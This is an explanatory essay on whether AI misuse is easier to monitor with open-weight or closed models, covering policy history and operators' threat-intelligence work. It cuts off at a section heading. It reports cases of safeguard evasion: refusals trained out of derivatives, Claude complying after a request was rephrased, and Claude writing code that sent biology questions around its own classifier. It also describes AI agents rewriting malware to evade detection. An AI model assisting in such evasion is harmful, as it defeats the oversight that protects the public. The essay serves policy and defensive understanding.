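# Is misuse of dangerous AI easier to monitor when the technology is open or when it is in private hands?

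## The claim, its terms and its premises

Monitoring the misuse of artificial intelligence means noticing when someone uses an AI system to cause serious harm, tracing the harm to a person or group, and informing someone who can act. People who work on AI policy disagree about which systems make this easier. Some developers publish their systems online for anyone to download, inspect and alter. Others keep theirs on computers they control and give customers access through an app. Supporters of publication argue that many people can watch a public technology, while a company working in private can abuse its system, or lose control of it, without anyone outside finding out. Critics answer that a downloaded copy runs on a stranger's computer, where the developer cannot monitor it and nobody can recall it.

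The dispute goes back at least to 2015, when a group of technologists founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. It became a question of US federal policy in the summer of 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Much of the American technology industry signed a letter that summer defending open models in general.

In this debate, misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm. A fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails is misusing it, and so is a company or government that uses its own system against the public. Accidents are not misuse, but accidents inside companies come up often in the argument because the same outsiders would have to detect both.

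### Weights, and who holds them

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned during training. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes them as the parameters that let a model turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training a large model takes a great deal of money and skill, but copying the finished weights takes neither, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without repeating the training.

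An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. A closed model's weights stay with the developer or its chosen partners. Other people can use it only through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers), if they can use it at all. There are several degrees of openness between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one released with everything that went into it.

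| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who can see what users ask | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer lets them in |
| App or API | The developer or a chosen partner | Whoever runs the service | The answers to their own requests |
| Gated download | The developer and approved applicants | Whoever runs each copy | The weights, for approved applicants |
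| Published weights | Anyone | Whoever runs each copy | The weights |
| Full release | Anyone | Whoever runs each copy | Weights, training data, code and documentation |

With a gated download, the developer has a list of people who took a copy but cannot see what they do with it, and a single recipient can make the file available to everyone by passing it on. Releasing the code and training data along with the weights matters a good deal to researchers. CSET notes that training data may help explain a model's outputs, and that anyone who wants to replicate a model needs nearly all of its components. But the fuller release has no effect on monitoring users, because the code and training data contain no record of who is running the model or why.

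In software, "open-source" has a fixed meaning, with ten criteria, and many open-weight models fail them because their licences restrict what people may do. Politicians and executives often say "open-source AI" anyway, and usually mean open weights.

A model's operator is whoever runs it for users and can therefore see their requests. The operator of a closed model is normally the developer or a cloud company working with it. Open-weight models can have operators too, since many firms run them on their own servers and sell access, and these firms can see their customers' requests just as OpenAI can. But a person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine is their own operator, and no third party sees their requests. Some use of open-weight models can therefore be monitored, although only closed models always have an operator other than the public.

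Developers and operators try to stop a model from helping with harm through safeguards: they train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and enforce rules on accounts. Someone who holds the weights can leave out the filters and train away the refusals, and has no account to lose. A derivative is a model made by modifying, merging or compressing published weights. An uncensored model is a derivative whose refusals have been deliberately removed. A derivative can be dangerous without that removal. For example, *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, mentions that cybercriminals have used WormGPT, a tool built on the open GPT-J model, to write malware and convincing phishing emails.

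The same article argues against calling AI simply open or closed. Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), operational controls and records, the application built on top, and the people involved. Each can be more or less open regardless of the others. They criticize policymakers for looking almost only at weights, and cite the US government's main study of the subject, published in 2024, as an example. For monitoring, operational records deserve more attention than they get. A company could publish a model's weights but keep the logs of its own service secret, or keep the weights secret but show the logs to an auditor. Calling the AI open or closed therefore tells a regulator little about what anyone can see.

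### What there is to watch

People who say that AI is easy or hard to monitor may have any of four different things in mind.

People who talk about monitoring AI may mean watching any of four things. The first is the model itself, including what it can do, how well its safeguards hold and whether it has flaws its makers missed. The second is its users, including what they ask for, from which accounts and how often. The third is its effects, such as a phishing email or a fake photograph on a website, which victims and police can find without knowing that AI was involved. The fourth is the organisation that controls the model, including its plans, its internal use of the system and its record of admitting failures.

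An observer may be able to monitor a model, its users or its operator's conduct without being able to monitor the other two. Any researcher can take apart a model whose weights are published, but she can't learn from the weights who uses it. An operator can follow its users in detail through its logs, but outsiders can't see those logs, which are in any case a poor guide to the conduct of the operator's own management. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that openness is not a binary variable but "a vector with multiple dimensions". His example of an extreme was a laboratory with webcams and microphones always on, so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings. Such a laboratory would reveal more about its conduct than any release of weights could.

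Monitoring also involves noticing misuse, tracing it and stopping it, and success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Suppose a bank's security staff notice a wave of fluent, personalised fraud emails. To trace the emails, they must connect them with a person, and it would help to know which model he used and through which service. To stop the fraud, somebody has to close an account, arrest the sender, fix the weakness he exploits or take away his tool.

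Publishing a model removes the option of taking it away from a misuser. CSET observes that once a developer has opened a model, nobody can later close it or effectively contain it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from this loss of control, but argues that governments can still use export law if they apply it at the right chokepoints. Other ways to stop a misuser remain after publication, but they all depend on somebody having noticed and traced him.

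### From OpenAI's founding to Zuckerberg's essay

The belief that wide distribution protects against misuse is older than the belief that it helps with monitoring. When its founders announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, they wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and spread widely. The version on OpenAI's website today (OpenAI, 2015) has the phrase "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the original ended "as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the press release with that ending on the day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The founders put a limit on distribution from the beginning but did not specify what it was.

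Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chairs, explained the reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to put it in as many hands as possible, so that no small group monopolized its power. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that a great many AIs would similarly stop the occasional bad actor. This argument relies on good people to counteract bad ones, so the good must be more numerous or better equipped. Neither man suggested that anyone would be able to monitor the bad actors.

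The blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, objected within a week. He imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, who publishes her findings but waits to switch on a very powerful system until she has tested it. Dr. Amoral downloads the findings and switches the system on immediately. Publication, he argued, lets the most careless person in the world decide when such a system is used. In August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander took back part of the objection. He explained that in 2015 he and others had expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have given anyone who downloaded them the abilities of a frontier laboratory. It turned out to need enormous computing power, so a person with the weights can use a model but not improve on it. He still expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run, but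 he does not want to spend effort on banning them now.

Bostrom was the first to separate the kinds of openness carefully. When he wrote, "openness" mostly meant publishing source code and research. He thought more of it could tighten the race between developers and leave the leader unable to pause for safety work. He also doubted Altman's counterweights, because AIs copied from one template might all contain the same flaw. But he saw a case for letting outsiders look. He suggested that developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because the abilities are tested all the time and the safety is not. Outside experts could correct that bias. He therefore recommended partial openness, in which outsiders would be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. They could do much of this without having its code.

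The best-known statement of the case for public scrutiny is Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It concedes that malicious people can abuse open models, but argues that the same is true of proprietary technology and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". It also calls for helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Scrutiny replaces counterweights here as the main reason to expect safety, but the statement is short and does not explain how scrutiny of a model would reveal what a particular abuser is doing with it.

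In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave both reasons in an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which presented Meta's Llama models as good for innovation and security. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* quoted the essay's answer to the fear of misuse, which was that if AI is widely deployed, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". The magazine contrasted this with the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI who had left Google to speak about the technology's dangers. Hinton accepted that open source works well for operating systems, but he told *Wired* that AI models are different because people cannot scrutinise them in the same way. A programmer can find an error by reading source code line by line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers with no explanatory comments.

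Both companies later changed their positions. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and the company released an open-weight model that August. Zuckerberg moved away from openness, and Nobel and colleagues point to his July 2025 statement that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

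Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July. Reports disagree on who signed it because the list grew quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, were missing. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 for the same day, including OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. Google and Amazon had signed by then, but Anthropic never did.

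Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights maintain competition among suppliers, keep customers from depending on one provider, and let small firms and universities build on advanced models. Two paragraphs in the middle address safety. They say that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that when there are only a handful of them, each is a single point of failure. The signatories argue that open models let a broad community examine their behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They compare this with open-source software, where transparency has sometimes proved more secure than obscurity.

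The signatories concede in those paragraphs that developers cannot control published weights and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They do not think this justifies a ban, because defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. The largest industry coalition in favour of open weights has claimed that failures and abuses of closed models are hard to see, but not that misuse of open models is easy to follow. The signatories say only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they give no incident or measurement to support either this or their claim about closed models.

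Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. But he wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, because it is "very difficult" to put guardrails on them or monitor how people use them, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or necessarily help defenders more than attackers. The letter's signatories had made only the weaker claim that openness allows such work.

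Amodei proposed mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover biological, cyber and alignment risks (alignment is whether a system pursues the aims its makers intend). He thought testing, rather than prior assumptions, should determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether better training methods can reduce the danger. A ban on American businesses using open models would not address his concern, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

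He also ranked misuse of open weights as his second-greatest fear, behind an authoritarian government having stronger models than America's. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. That model would be closed, and no outsider would be monitoring it. On this point, the letter's critic and its signatories disagree less than their quarrel suggests.

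Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and many other signatories host those models or build products on them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei mentions the accusation that his company wanted a ban to protect its business.

The White House's next step favoured the signatories. In early August it was finalising a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption was for models made by US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

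### The argument in four premises

Nobody in this history sets out the claim about monitoring in full. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows:

1. Misuse of open-weight models leaves traces that outsiders can see.
2. Many independent inspectors find more than a few insiders do.
3. People who hold a capability in private can abuse it, or it can fail, without outsiders knowing.
4. Somebody can act on what the outsiders see.

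Therefore misuse of dangerous AI is easier to monitor when the technology is open than when it is in private hands.

The premise about traces concerns users and effects. The traces might be derivatives that people post on public websites, advertisements for criminal tools, or malware that investigators recover from a victim's computer. CSET notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub make it possible to track a large share of open models, including who develops them and when a new version appears. It also warns that people can use and alter models privately, and that bad actors will not be transparent about it. Since the conclusion is a comparison, the public, or somebody working for the public, must be able to learn more from the traces than an operator would have learned from its records.

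The premise about inspectors comes from open-source software and concerns the model. It is central to both the Mozilla statement and the 2026 letter. To use it to support a conclusion about misuse, a defender of the claim has to show how knowing what a model can do leads to knowing what somebody is doing with it. The letter does not show this.

Private abuse and hidden failure are problems within an organisation. Bostrom was concerned with them when he recommended that outsiders supervise a project's plans and goals, as was Amodei in his example of a secret Chinese model. Much depends on what "private" excludes, because a company may keep its weights to itself and still admit auditors, publish reports on misuse or answer to a regulator. A company that publishes its weights may also be secretive about everything else.

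The premise about action is needed because seeing misuse amounts to monitoring only if someone acts on it. The action may be a repair, as when one team finds a weakness in a model and another fixes it, or a policy adopted after the harm. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that societies hate preparing for a disaster but react fiercely once they have had some experience of one, and he cites the attacks of September 2001, Covid and the recent intrusion at Hugging Face. If criminals use open models for serious hacking, he expects the damage to be obvious and a ban to follow quickly. His argument assumes that people will notice the harm while there is still time to act, and he admits that an attack with a biological weapon might come without a smaller one before it.

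All four assume that keeping a model closed is a real alternative to publishing it, though people on both sides tend to leave this unstated. A closed model's weights can leak or be stolen, and another developer, perhaps in another country, can publish something just as capable. Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate from October 2025 that open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average, and Alexander puts the gap at roughly six. If a capability will be public within half a year whatever one company decides, the company's decision affects when outsiders get it but hardly affects whether they do.

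In the policy debate, the marginal risk of a release means the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. It may be small if an equally capable open model is already available, even if the two models together are dangerous. Displacement means the movement of misusers from a closely monitored model to a less monitored one. An operator who catches a fraudster and closes his account may have prevented the fraud, or the fraudster may download a model and run it at home instead.

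## What the operator of a closed model can see

Every request to a closed model and every answer from it passes through computers that the operator controls, so the operator can record each customer's requests, compare them over time and refuse further service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can still do after release: monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things to that copy.

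AI companies also watch the AI agents that work inside their own organisations, but the threat reports they publish are about customers.

### From sign-up to ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short description of the company's methods, divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Attribution means working out who is behind the activity, and strengthening means using what investigators have learned to improve the safeguards. Leads come from automatic tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. An operator starts collecting evidence before these steps, when a customer opens an account.

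An account usually comes with an email address, a means of payment and a record of where the customer connects from. These details can link accounts that look unrelated, though they do not show what the customer is doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account opened under a randomly generated email address. Its log-ins came through servers that a group of banned accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller who was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

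Anthropic can also require proof of identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans customers who fail to provide it. This stops people without convincing documents but may not stop those who have stolen an identity. One Russian-speaking criminal operation in the September report captured victims' sessions while the victims were completing genuine identity checks at other services.

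Logged requests are usually the most revealing evidence, because people have to tell the model what they want. Members of three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location when they registered, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in their conversations with the model. In Bangladesh, someone used 29 accounts and a program called fake_news_3.py to produce made-up political stories in batches.

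No staff could read everything customers write, so operators use classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular kinds of request. A classifier can block a request, flag the account for human review, or both. Anthropic has classifiers for dangerous biology, for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another model. The biological safeguards are stricter on its stronger models. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu did all the work with models from the company's weakest class, because the classifiers on its stronger models blocked the work.

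Human investigators then look for patterns across conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play and showed neither the deception nor the charges to the victim. Over two weeks in April 2026, investigators found more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people.

Once the investigators are satisfied that misuse took place, the operator closes the accounts and sometimes bans the whole organisation behind them. It may also share details that help others recognise the same people. Anthropic told Apple and Google how the dating apps had deceived their app reviewers, and told other AI companies how the studio had been using their models.

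Most of these steps are possible only for whoever runs the model.

| Step | What the operator works from | Who could do it if the user runs the weights himself |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment checks | Sign-up details, cards, connection records | Nobody |
| Identity checks | Documents the customer supplies | The distributor of a gated download, once, before handing over the file |
| Logging | Requests and answers | Only the user |
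| Classifiers | Requests as they arrive | Only the user, who can switch them off |
| Human investigation | Logs and public sources | Police, journalists and security firms, from traces outside the model |
| Bans | Control of the service | Nobody |
| Reports to companies or police | Whatever the investigation found | Anyone with evidence |

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to the API. A developer whose customers all use an API it controls can check who they are, monitor them for misuse and enforce its rules, but nobody can generally do this centrally for an open-weight model. Firms that host open-weight models for paying customers can also take every step in the table.

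### What the operators have caught

Anthropic's September report describes cases in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of Claude. Together they are strong evidence that an operator can see things that outsiders cannot. In several cases, though, the first clue came from someone else, or a ban achieved little.

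One investigation began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but the combination of this research and a military setting worried the staff enough to investigate further. They traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

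Anthropic banned the accounts, helped partners take down the networks that had disguised the traffic, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator returned within days. Within weeks its developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developers had presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic does not say how long the platform had existed before the classifier blocked that request. It noticed and traced the misuse successfully, but the research on the virus continued after the ban.

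In another case, the first clue came from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city with many scam compounds. OpenAI's investigators followed the lead and found people using ChatGPT to run fake romances, sell false investments, invent gambling prizes and impersonate the police. Judging by the scammers' own messages, they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared what it knew with other companies and the authorities, but it does not say how many accounts there were or how long they had been active.

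The logs also contained records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape. OpenAI took these as signs that some of the people running the scams might be victims of trafficking. The recipient of a scam message could not have learned this from the message. But OpenAI began this investigation only because of a tip from WhatsApp. Tips also started two of Anthropic's cases. One came from OpenAI and led to a person mass-producing political tweets in Kenya, in batches of 50. The other came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and led to a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic.

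A third case shows how an operator can use records that nobody else has. A French advertising agency ran about 70 invented news websites, which together published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and looked to readers like unconnected local papers. Anthropic's investigators, who were already looking into influence operations in the region, linked all the sites to a single Claude account. One clue was that on 11 September 2025 the sites had published almost identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The company writes that it disrupted the network early, before real readers took much notice. But most of the social media accounts supporting the sites dated from June and July 2025, and the report covers only activity stopped from December on, so the agency probably ran the network for at least four months.

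The companies' reports have changed most on cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it suspected of working for a state. The group had Claude carry out attacks largely on its own instead of asking it for advice. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it. Anthropic caught one group and published what it learned, but could not stop others from adopting the method.

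One of the later groups, whose members Anthropic connects with Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The report does not explain how Anthropic noticed this group. Microsoft described part of the same activity in July, apparently from the victims' side, and readers cannot tell which company saw it first.

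OpenAI's most recent report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russians had set up a false research centre and recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Much of what the centre published was these recruits' original research, so a reader searching its website for machine-written text could have missed the operation, but OpenAI could see the operation's managers using ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered an entire false think tank, complete with copied academic papers and an index of national sovereignty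 that favoured Russia.

Google uses more than its logs to find misuse. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined evidence from Gemini, Google's model, with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins. At the same time, Google announced that it had identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way of using a flaw unknown to the software's makers) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. A company without any AI model could have made a discovery like this by investigating break-ins. The tracker's November edition also covers the misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

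All of these companies choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical. In the biological cases it understandably withholds the countries, the institutions and most of the technical detail, so outsiders cannot check them. The companies also have an interest in the conclusion, because a long list of disrupted criminals is good advertising for closed models. One section of Anthropic's report accuses seven Chinese AI companies of copying Claude, and the company's chief executive had called in July for a crackdown on such copying. The accusation may still be true, but a company with other interests might have picked other cases.

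Nobody can count the misuse that operators failed to detect. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and attributes this to their safeguards. Some evidence supports that explanation. Staff at Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies, gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills and switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. But Anthropic would also have found nothing if more capable criminals were using the strongest models and hiding it better. Anthropic's report does include failures that the company discovered afterwards. In one group of cases involving Chinese security officials, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user rephrased it, and in another it complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it.

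### How many alarms are false

A classifier's verdict alone is not enough reason to ban someone. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 90 malicious accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones.

- Malicious accounts flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Honest accounts flagged: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
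- Share of flags that are right: 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

The classifier judges 99.9% of honest customers correctly, and yet eleven out of every twelve accounts it flags are honest. Misuse is so rare in this example that a tiny error rate among honest customers produces far more flags than all the criminals together. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

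*pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If only 10 of the million accounts were malicious, less than 1% of the accounts flagged by the same classifier would be malicious. With 100 malicious accounts, the classifier would have to cut its false alarms from about 1,000 to 90 for half of its flags to be correct.

Investigators can do much better by adding a second kind of evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they check payment and connection records for the 1,090 flagged accounts, and that this check flags 90% of the malicious ones and only 1% of the honest ones. That leaves 81 malicious accounts and 10 honest ones, so about 89% of the accounts they still suspect are malicious. But they now miss 19 malicious accounts instead of 10. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent among honest customers. This is optimistic, because a security researcher who asks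 about malware may also use a service that hides her location, which would make her look suspicious on both checks.

Anthropic's September report gives no error rates for its real classifiers. It does describe a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, in which Anthropic's staff found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So even in a group selected for suspicion, a person had to read the material to decide which efforts were concerning.

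### Where the operator's view ends

Sometimes reading the material does not settle the question either. Companies pay security testers to break into their systems, and a good tester asks for much the same help as a thief. One member of an extortion group claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies the group had robbed. The operators of a Chinese espionage campaign included two computing students, one of whom was applying for jobs at a security firm. Safeguards can also block legitimate work, as they did when investigators at Hugging Face were responding to an attack.

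A user's intention is at least as hard to judge in biology. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to design toxins and venom molecules, largely for declared medical purposes. The classifier let nearly all of this work through, as intended, because the company had built it to keep known biological weapons from novices. A new painkiller and a new poison may start from the same molecule, and the company concludes that a classifier cannot allow one and block the other when the user's intention is unknown. It now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to approved users. The same difficulty arose in a more ordinary case, that of a Russian buyer who was evading European trade controls. He asked for price quotations, tender documents and supplier searches, and no single request was unusual.

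An attacker can also pose as a customer by stealing an API key, which works like a password and identifies the customer's software to the model. The attacker's requests then appear in the logs as the customer's. Checking the customer's identity does not help, since the customer is real and honest. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. He listed 42 organisations as targets and broke into at least 14. Another group used a single stolen key for about three weeks. In both cases the keys were stolen from Anthropic's customers, not through a fault in the company's own security. The customers unknowingly paid for the attacks and helped disguise them.

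Each operator also sees only its own part of a job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that the company was increasingly finding people who used several AI models for one purpose, and the February 2026 report of the same title adds that they may use different models at different stages of the work. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to its human staff and a third to make pictures. The companies can compare notes when every model has an operator, as they did in that case, but not when one of the models runs on the user's own computers. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build targeting software, with sites in Taiwan as its default example, had connected the software to a model of his own.

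Operators do not keep the requests of some customers. This arrangement, called zero data retention, is popular with businesses that handle confidential material. An automatic filter may still block a request as it arrives, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a month later has no record to review. The platform that served the virologists had used such a service to conceal its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through similar services after the bans. Anthropic now considers data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biology.

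An operator can follow a project only while the people behind it keep using the model, but in some cases it can see misuse earlier than other companies can. Anthropic may see people planning a propaganda campaign and writing the posts, whereas a social media company generally finds the campaign once the posts are already circulating. After publication, Anthropic depends on public sources and other companies to find out whether anybody read the posts.

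Banning a user may not stop the misuse if they have already built a tool that runs without the operator's model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. He removed a step that would have required a warrant. Anthropic banned him, but this did not affect the finished system, which the service runs on its own computers with a local model. Weapons developers in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a simulator that worked without Claude.

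### The privacy cost of reading requests

An operator can monitor misuse this way only if it stores what customers write and lets its staff read some of it. In the invented example, investigators would look into the accounts of about 1,000 honest people to find 90 malicious ones. Staff may also read messages from people who are not customers. Victims on the dating apps thought they were writing to a possible partner, and Anthropic found in a sample of the conversations that some of them had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

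According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. When Anthropic investigated, it therefore found material from people who had chosen a different company. One of them, probably connected with the Chinese army, had uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Another had included working passwords for a Russian government database. An employee of a Chinese technology company had uploaded the plans for its main AI project. Anthropic described all three cases publicly without naming the individuals.

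An operator that can discover a police state's surveillance in its logs, such as the cameras in Chengdu, can also discover a journalist's sources or a competitor's plans. What it does with that information depends on its own rules and on the law of the country where it works. Governments know that the logs exist, and Anthropic publishes reports on government requests for data, including one for each half of 2024.

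Some of the signs that investigators rely on, such as anonymous email addresses and services that hide a user's location, are common among fraudsters but also among dissidents, who have good reasons for caution. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases meant any harm, and it withheld their names because publication could endanger them. It still banned the accounts it had investigated and, in the chikungunya case, shared its findings with governments. Toh and Jain want to keep the weights of the most capable models off the internet, but they count private use on one's own computer among the real benefits of open weights.

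## What can still be seen after weights are published

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer does not have to let any company store or read their requests. A hospital with confidential records may want open weights for this reason, and so may a fraudster. The developer cannot tell the two apart and usually does not know that either exists. But people also share modified versions of the models on public websites, write software around them and connect them to the internet, and outsiders can collect evidence of this without the developer's help.

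### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If it had contained a similar fault, OpenAI could have taken down its own page but not the copies people had already downloaded.

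A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but nobody has to install it. People misusing the model have a reason not to, since weak safeguards help them, and they can keep using the copy they downloaded. When a company fixes the filter on a closed model, the fix applies to every customer, including a fraudster who had found a way around it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu that publishes model weights. They list many benefits of open weights but write that after release a developer cannot observe how people use the model, recognise patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. They recommend looking for indirect signs instead, such as abuse of comparable closed systems and changes in the derivatives that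 people publish. A developer of open-weight models may therefore have to learn how criminals use them partly from the operators of closed ones. Tse and colleagues accept that such signs can reveal kinds of misuse but do not make up for what the developer can no longer observe.

Public bodies take a similar view. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose drafters acknowledged in July 2025 that misuse is hard to monitor after release. They encouraged developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The UK government's AI Security Institute also considers open-weight models harder to safeguard, because people can share and modify them without oversight. There is no real dispute, then, about who can see users' requests, so if publication helps with monitoring, it must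 be through what outsiders can find for themselves.

### Listings and family trees

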